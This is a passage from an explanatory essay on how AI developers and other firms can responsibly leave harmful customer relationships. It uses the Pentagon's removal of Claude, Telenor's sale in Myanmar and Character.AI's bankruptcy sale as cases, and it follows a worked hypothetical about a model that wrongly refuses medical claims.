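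The removal took longer than planned. By 10 September, more than six months after the president's order, about a tenth of the migration remained, and meeting Michael's target would bring the total to about seven months. The court cases may have reduced the urgency. After the March ruling in California, the government removed the labels and let employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But in April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. A hospital group or city government with one model built into dozens of systems has less money and fewer engineers than the Pentagon, and could easily need as long.

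### Microsoft's partial exit

In September 2025, Microsoft enforced its existing terms by withdrawing services from one Israeli military unit, but kept the rest of its business with the defence ministry. Microsoft could switch off those services itself because it hosted them, whereas Anthropic could not switch off Claude on the Pentagon's systems.

The partial exit may not have stopped the alleged surveillance, though it ended Microsoft's part in it. The Guardian reported in *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) that the unit appeared to have moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre in early August, within days of the newspaper's first report and about seven weeks before Microsoft disabled anything. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

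Microsoft might have had more leverage if it had acted before the story became public, while the data was still on its servers. It could have required the unit to delete the recordings or accept an audit in order to keep its access. But given its privacy commitments, Microsoft may not have known enough to make such demands. The remaining contracts give it some influence over the ministry, though a company can also cite that influence to justify keeping them.

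### What EU law now says

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires large companies to look for and deal with human rights and environmental harms in their supply chains. The original text required a company, as a last resort, to end a relationship over a severe harm if there was no reasonable prospect of fixing it. Legislators removed this duty in February 2026, as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on business.

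If other measures fail, a company must still avoid new or extended dealings with the partner connected to the harm. Where the law governing the contract allows, it must also suspend the relationship while it uses its leverage to get a stronger action plan carried out. It need not suspend if doing so would cause harm manifestly more severe than the original harm, but it must be able to justify that judgement to the authorities. If it does suspend, it must give reasonable notice, deal with the effects and keep the decision under review.

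The amended directive will apply from July 2029, and only to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and to foreign companies with over €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. More importantly for AI developers, it covers a company's suppliers, but on the customer side it covers only partners that distribute, transport or store the company's products on its behalf. It would therefore not oblige a developer to act against the software company's refusals, although its rules on suspension are a useful model.

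Removing the duty to terminate gives companies more time to press for change, and it prevents a rushed exit when workers or patients depend on the relationship. But if suspending a partner doesn't bring change, the company can legally leave the relationship suspended indefinitely, so a developer that adopts these rules should add its own deadline.

### Conditions for staying

A developer that stays should first state what it wants the customer to change, specifically enough that both sides can tell whether it has happened. For example, it could ask that a clinician review every refusal before the patient receives it. A request to "improve oversight" is too vague, because the software company could satisfy it with a training video.

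The goal needs a deadline, which should be shorter when the harm is severe. SOMO also suggests allowing less time when a partner has broken the rules repeatedly or when continued engagement could make matters worse. In the claims case, the developer could require review of urgent claims from the first day and of all claims within three months. It should tell the customer at the start that it will close the claims service if the customer misses the deadline.

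The developer then needs evidence that doesn't come only from the customer. It could ask for monthly figures on how many refusals clinicians reviewed and overturned, and have an outside doctor check a random sample of 200. A clinician who approves 400 refusals an hour isn't reviewing them, even if the figures show a review rate of 100%. The developer should also ask patients' groups whether anything has changed, and not only groups likely to agree with it.

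A developer that stays should publish an account of why it stayed, what it demanded and what happened. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether it is pressing for change or doing nothing. Confidentiality may prevent it from naming the customer, but it can still disclose, for example, that it has allowed one health-care customer to continue until 30 June on stated conditions.

The American companies that stayed in South Africa under apartheid met some of these conditions. In 1977, Leon Sullivan, a minister and a director of General Motors, wrote them a code that required desegregated workplaces and equal pay, and consultants graded the companies' progress each year. In 1985, he gave South Africa two years to abolish apartheid. It did not, and in June 1987 he called on the companies to leave. His code had improved some workplaces, but for eight years it had no deadline for ending apartheid,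 which critics accused the companies of supporting.

The developer can reasonably extend its deadline by a few weeks if the software company has hired its clinicians and is reviewing 90% of refusals by 30 June. If the company has only promised to start hiring, the developer should close the claims service on the original date.

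## What is left behind after exit, and who answers for it?

Suppose the developer closes the claims service on 30 June because the software company never hired its clinicians. The model stops refusing claims that day, but the developer still has months of medical records in its logs and a version of the model fine-tuned on old claims. The service has wrongly refused about 900 patients since October, and they may still be without treatment. The developer can delete what it holds, but it can control what others hold only through contracts it signed before leaving. It can do almost nothing about model weights it has published.

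### What the developer still controls

| What remains | Who holds it | What the developer can do after exit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers and logs | Developer | Delete them, return them or keep some as evidence |
| Fine-tuned model on the developer's servers | Developer | Delete it, or store it switched off |
| Records and answers saved elsewhere | Customers and resellers | Ask for deletion, and sue if a contract requires it |
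| Model copy on a customer's own machines | Customer | End the licence and withhold upgrades |
| Published weights | Anyone | Stop distributing them and warn users |
| Business sold to someone else | Buyer | Enforce any conditions in the sale contract |

The Pentagon ran its own copies of Claude, so Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon to remove them. Published weights are even harder to withdraw. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weight files and a powerful enough computer can run the model without contacting the developer. The developer can end the licence, but it doesn't know who has copies, and people who want to misuse the model will ignore the licence. In 2023, about a week after Meta announced its LLaMA model for approved researchers, someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating.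 A warning and a safer replacement would still help honest users.

Deleting a customer's records doesn't remove what a model has learnt from them, so a developer that trained a model on those records may have to delete or retrain the model too. US regulators have sometimes insisted on this. In 2022, a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms it had built with data collected from young children without their parents' consent.

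### Telenor's sale in Myanmar

The most detailed official account of a failed exit concerns Telenor, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Norwegian state. Telenor left Myanmar because of a military coup, not a new commitment, so the case is only an analogy. But Telenor, like an AI developer, held sensitive records about millions of people who had no say in its departure.

Telenor had about 18 million users in Myanmar when the army seized power on 1 February 2021. The new regime pressed it to switch on equipment for intercepting calls and messages as they happened. Telenor had installed and tested the equipment, but activating it would have breached sanctions and endangered users, so the company refused and decided it had to leave the country.

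According to the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2025), Telenor considered leaving Myanmar by returning its licence to the government, shutting the network down abruptly, or selling the business. It chose to sell, arguing that users, hospitals and banks would keep their phone service, employees would keep their jobs, and Myanmar would keep a fourth operator independent of the regime. On 8 July, it announced a sale to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million.

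Later that month, SOMO complained on behalf of 474 civil society organisations in Myanmar to the contact point, a government body that hears complaints under the OECD guidelines for multinational companies. The organisations feared that the regime would get Telenor's records of users' calls and locations from the new owner and use them to find its opponents.

By November, Telenor knew that the regime would probably approve the sale only if a local company took a majority stake. M1's eventual partner, Shwe Byain Phyu, was publicly known to have close ties to the army, so Telenor could no longer argue that the sale would preserve an independent operator. Telenor checked the partner's background but never spoke to the company. The sale closed on 25 March 2022, and the new owners received the stored user data and the interception equipment.

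Telenor had already been giving customer data to the regime. It received 153 requests for past customer data in 2021, up from 97 in 2020, and complied with every one that came from the regime after the coup. A request could cover several people, and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that Telenor had handed over data on 1,300 customers.

Telenor told the contact point that it had considered deleting the data before the sale. But its data centre was in an area under martial law, where employees who deleted records could have faced execution. Deletion would also have taken so long that the army would probably have noticed partway through.

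### What Telenor should have done

The contact point accepted that every option carried severe risks, including for Telenor's 734 employees in Myanmar, and that protecting employees is a core part of respecting human rights. It still found that Telenor's due diligence was inadequate for the dangers involved. Telenor had systematically put its employees' safety first, when it should have weighed the risks to employees and customers case by case. The contact point thought it unlikely that every measure to help customers would have put employees in too much danger.

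Telenor could have told the users most at risk how the regime might misuse their data and how to protect themselves. It could also have spoken confidentially with the groups behind the complaint, but it delayed formal mediation until after the sale. The human rights assessment it gave the contact point covered abandonment and insolvency but not the sale it had chosen. The contact point found that Telenor should have thoroughly reassessed the sale once it learnt of the local-owner requirement.

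The contract with M1 was weak too. M1 had told Telenor that it hoped to continue its human rights work, but Telenor did not write this into the contract. The contact point concluded that Telenor should at least have required specific human rights policies and procedures.

Most of these problems were harder to fix after the coup. Telenor had no exit plan before February 2021, although the army had kept much of its power during Myanmar's partial move to democracy and had brutally persecuted the Rohingya minority in 2017. The contact point argued that with an earlier plan, Telenor could have looked for ways to store less data, prepared evacuations, taught customers about surveillance and worked with other companies to resist the army's demands. It recommended that companies plan their exit before entering such a market, but did not decide whether the guidelines had strictly required Telenor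 to do so.

Telenor (2025) rejected several of the findings. It called its exit forced, and argued that an employer can't give instructions that put its employees' lives at direct risk. It also complained that the contact point had left out information that Telenor considered too dangerous to disclose. It agreed that companies should plan their exit before entering unstable markets, but pointed out that such planning became a formal part of human rights standards only in 2022 or 2023.

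Telenor's argument is strongest on deletion, since no company should ask a technician to risk execution to erase a database. The contact point also admitted it could not fully judge the security risks, because it accepts only evidence it can share with both sides. But danger to employees in Myanmar doesn't obviously explain why a contract with a Lebanese company had no human rights terms. Telenor also could have seen in 2018, without a formal standard, that an army with a record of atrocities might one day want the company's customer records.

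Shutting down Telenor's network would not have protected its existing records, because the army could have seized the data centre. The sale had more effect on what happened afterwards, because the new owners could collect more data and use the interception equipment. To protect the existing records, Telenor would have had to keep fewer of them before the coup, although local rules may have limited how much it could delete.

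Thein and colleagues (2024) wrote about irresponsible exits from Myanmar. For example, the Japanese brewer Kirin decided after the coup to end its partnership with a military-owned conglomerate. In 2023, it completed the sale of its majority stake in Myanmar Brewery back to the brewery, which left the conglomerate as the sole owner.

### Telenor in court

On 8 April 2026, the Justice and Accountability Initiative, a Swedish nonprofit, sued Telenor in Norway on behalf of customers whose data the company had shared with Myanmar's army, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Myanmar Customers Sue Telecoms Giant Telenor for Sharing Private Data of Dissidents* (2026). In September, the court allowed the class action to proceed. Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken* reported that the case covers at least 1,253 people, who want about €9,000 each, or at least 130 million kroner in total. Telenor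 appealed the September ruling in October, according to Hasselgård and Nordahl's *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether Telenor is liable.

The claimants' lawyer, Jan Magne Langseth, argues that Telenor should have deleted all sensitive data before it sold the business (SOMO's *Telenor faces legal action over human rights abuses in Myanmar*). If the case reaches trial, the court may therefore have to consider whether Telenor could have deleted the data, a question the contact point could not fully investigate.

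Norwegian police raided Telenor's headquarters on 15 September. They suspect the company of aiding crimes against humanity by repeatedly giving customer data to Myanmar's regime, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). They also suspect it of breaking sanctions law, because the sale included surveillance equipment that Telenor did not have permission from Norway's foreign ministry to transfer. The police have made the company a formal suspect, a step that comes before any indictment, but no individual is under investigation.

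A Telenor customer has also complained to the European body that monitors Norway's compliance with EU-derived rules. He says the Norwegian authorities failed to protect his personal data when Telenor sold the business, according to Digi.no's *Telenor-kunde fra Myanmar klager Norge inn for Esa* (2026).

### Character.AI's bankruptcy sale

Character.AI, which ended open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The sale of its business is another analogy, since it follows from the bankruptcy rather than a new commitment. But as in Myanmar, a company is leaving and a new owner will take over people's private records.

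The proposed buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when Character.AI chose it as an initial bidder on 14 November (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Character.AI asked the court to keep the buyer's financial backer secret, but the judge required disclosure. The backer is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

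The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's sale. They said it covered conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, along with location-related data and risk scores the company had given to users it had flagged. They wanted the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's chats and other sensitive information. Under the November agreement, the buyer did not have to keep existing privacy protections, and Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the chats would move without users' further consent.

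Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid worth over $32 million, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The court scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around 31 December if the judge approves.

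Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the new owner with the platform, while minors' accounts and their data will not. Character.AI says this is not a sale of user data to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep running the service. Deleting everything would hurt adults who are attached to a character.

Excluding minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands, but it probably leaves some children's chats in the sale. A user who joined at 16 and is now 18 may have an adult account that includes conversations from childhood, and some teenagers gave a false age. The announcement also doesn't explain what will happen to the minors' data excluded from the sale.

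The buyer will get Character.AI's models as well. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company may have built them from data it had no right to collect or use, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether this happened. If minors' chats helped train the models, leaving minors' accounts out of the sale won't remove what the models learnt from those chats. But during a long pause, the bankrupt company may run out of money to keep the service going.

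Character.AI says the buyer is committed to Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. M1 gave Telenor a similar assurance, and users can rely on the buyer's commitment only if the contract or the court's order makes it binding. The nonprofit that bought the genetic-testing company 23andMe out of bankruptcy in 2025 agreed to follow the company's existing privacy policies and let customers delete their data. The judge could ask the same of Character.AI's buyer and also require it to give users a few weeks to delete their accounts before anything is transferred.

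Privacy law may limit what the buyer can do with users' chats. The law firm Spencer Fane warns in *The New Distressed Asset* that a bankruptcy sale may not override European or Californian privacy rules. But a user would have to discover a breach before complaining about it, and by then the buyer might have used or resold the chats.

### Delete the model, hand it over or pass it on?

Suppose the software company in the claims case paid to fine-tune two models, one for claims and one for the hospital's summaries. The developer could delete them, give the company the weights, or pass the whole account to a rival developer. The figures below compare how each choice would affect patients over the next 12 months.

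If the developer deletes the claims model, the software company needs two months to build an equally harmful substitute, so wrongful refusals total 1,000 over the year, as in the earlier calculation.

If the developer hands over the weights, the refusals continue and reach 1,200. The developer could no longer restrict the model or switch it off. It would also give away its own technology, because a full set of fine-tuned weights includes the underlying model. The company may have no right to the weights anyway. Another law firm, Baker Donelson, notes in *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* that fine-tuned weights can be impossible to transfer without consent.

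Passing the account to a rival could be the best choice or one of the worst. If the rival makes clinicians review every refusal from the start, wrongful refusals fall to 10 a month, or 120 over the year. If it doesn't, the total is again 1,200. The transfer is better than deletion if the chance of proper review is above about 19%, the point at which the expected total is roughly 1,000 (120 × 0.19 + 1,200 × 0.81).

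That chance may be lower than it looks. Switching suppliers would still cost the software company less than adding review, so the company would probably leave a rival that insisted on review. The developer should transfer the claims account only if the rival already requires review from its own customers and agrees in the transfer contract to require it of the software company too. The transfer would also give the rival patients' records that neither the patients nor the hospital agreed to send it.

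The developer can treat the two models differently. It should delete the claims model on 30 June and keep the summaries model running for the 84 days the hospital needs to approve a replacement. If the hospital wants to move to the rival, the developer can transfer that part of the account with the hospital's written consent.

The developer should return the training examples that the company supplied. The company could use them to rebuild the claims service, but it probably has its own copies, so withholding them would achieve little. The developer can at least mark the refusals that clinicians have found to be wrong, so that nobody trains another model to repeat them.

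Deleting the claims model could also destroy evidence. A patient who sues the insurer may need to show how the model treated similar claims. The developer should therefore give a copy to an independent custodian, who would keep it switched off and encrypted until the deadline for lawsuits has passed.

### Remedy after the developer has left

Ending a relationship doesn't cancel a company's duty to help remedy a harm it contributed to. The Norwegian National Contact Point applied this principle to Telenor almost four years after the company left Myanmar. The Contact Point did not decide exactly whether Telenor had contributed to the harm or was only linked to it, but expected Telenor's share of the remedy to match the extent of its contribution.

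In 2022, Telenor and SOMO agreed to explore a fund for people in Myanmar whose data put them in danger. The complainants later asked Telenor to contribute $180 million, or $10 for each former customer, more than the $105 million sale price. They wanted the fund to pay for secure communications and emergency grants, while Telenor wanted it only to raise awareness of digital risks. The mediation failed. In SOMO's *Telenor failed to respect human rights in Myanmar sale*, the complainants say that Telenor refused to discuss its contribution. Telenor says that they had introduced new demands.

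The contact point recommended that Telenor help pay for such a fund, but it can't order a company to pay. The class action could produce an enforceable award, but only for the customers it covers, even though the new owners may also hold other former users' data.

In the claims case, the first step towards a remedy is to find the patients whose claims were wrongly refused. The service refused 45,000 claims from October to June. Having clinicians review them all at $15 each would cost $675,000 and find about 900 wrongful refusals. The clinicians should start with patients who still need urgent treatment.

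The insurers issued the refusals, so they should bear most of the cost. The developer has a clear duty to help with the 20,000 refusals from March onwards, when it had already condemned the practice in writing but was still supplying the model. Its share of the review's cost for those months would be at most $300,000. It also owes something for the earlier months if it should have foreseen the harm sooner. The review only identifies the patients, and those who paid for their own treatment or became sicker while they waited are owed much more.

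A bankrupt developer may be unable to pay for any of this. Character.AI asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). People harmed by its chatbots might then have no claim against the buyer and have to compete with other creditors for a share of the proceeds. A developer that sells risky services could protect the people it harms by buying insurance or setting money aside while it is still solvent.

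### Planning the exit at the start

Telenor's own review found it unclear whether thinking about exit earlier would have made much practical difference, but the contact point was confident that it would have. The contact point is probably right, at least about stored data, because a company can delete old records safely and cheaply in normal times but may be unable to do so in a crisis.

Suppose the hospital sends 400 patient records a day to the developer. If the developer keeps each record for two years, it will hold 292,000 when it leaves, compared with 12,000 if it deletes each one after 30 days. Before the hospital starts using the service, the developer should decide how long to keep records, who may take over the account, and whether any customer may run its own copy of the model. It can then write these decisions into the contract.

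Keeping less data can make it harder to help people later. If the developer deleted all its records after 30 days, it couldn't identify a patient whose claim the model refused six months ago. It could instead delete the medical text after 30 days and keep only the claim number, date and decision of each refusal for several years. The insurer could match the claim number to a patient, and the developer would no longer hold anyone's diagnosis.
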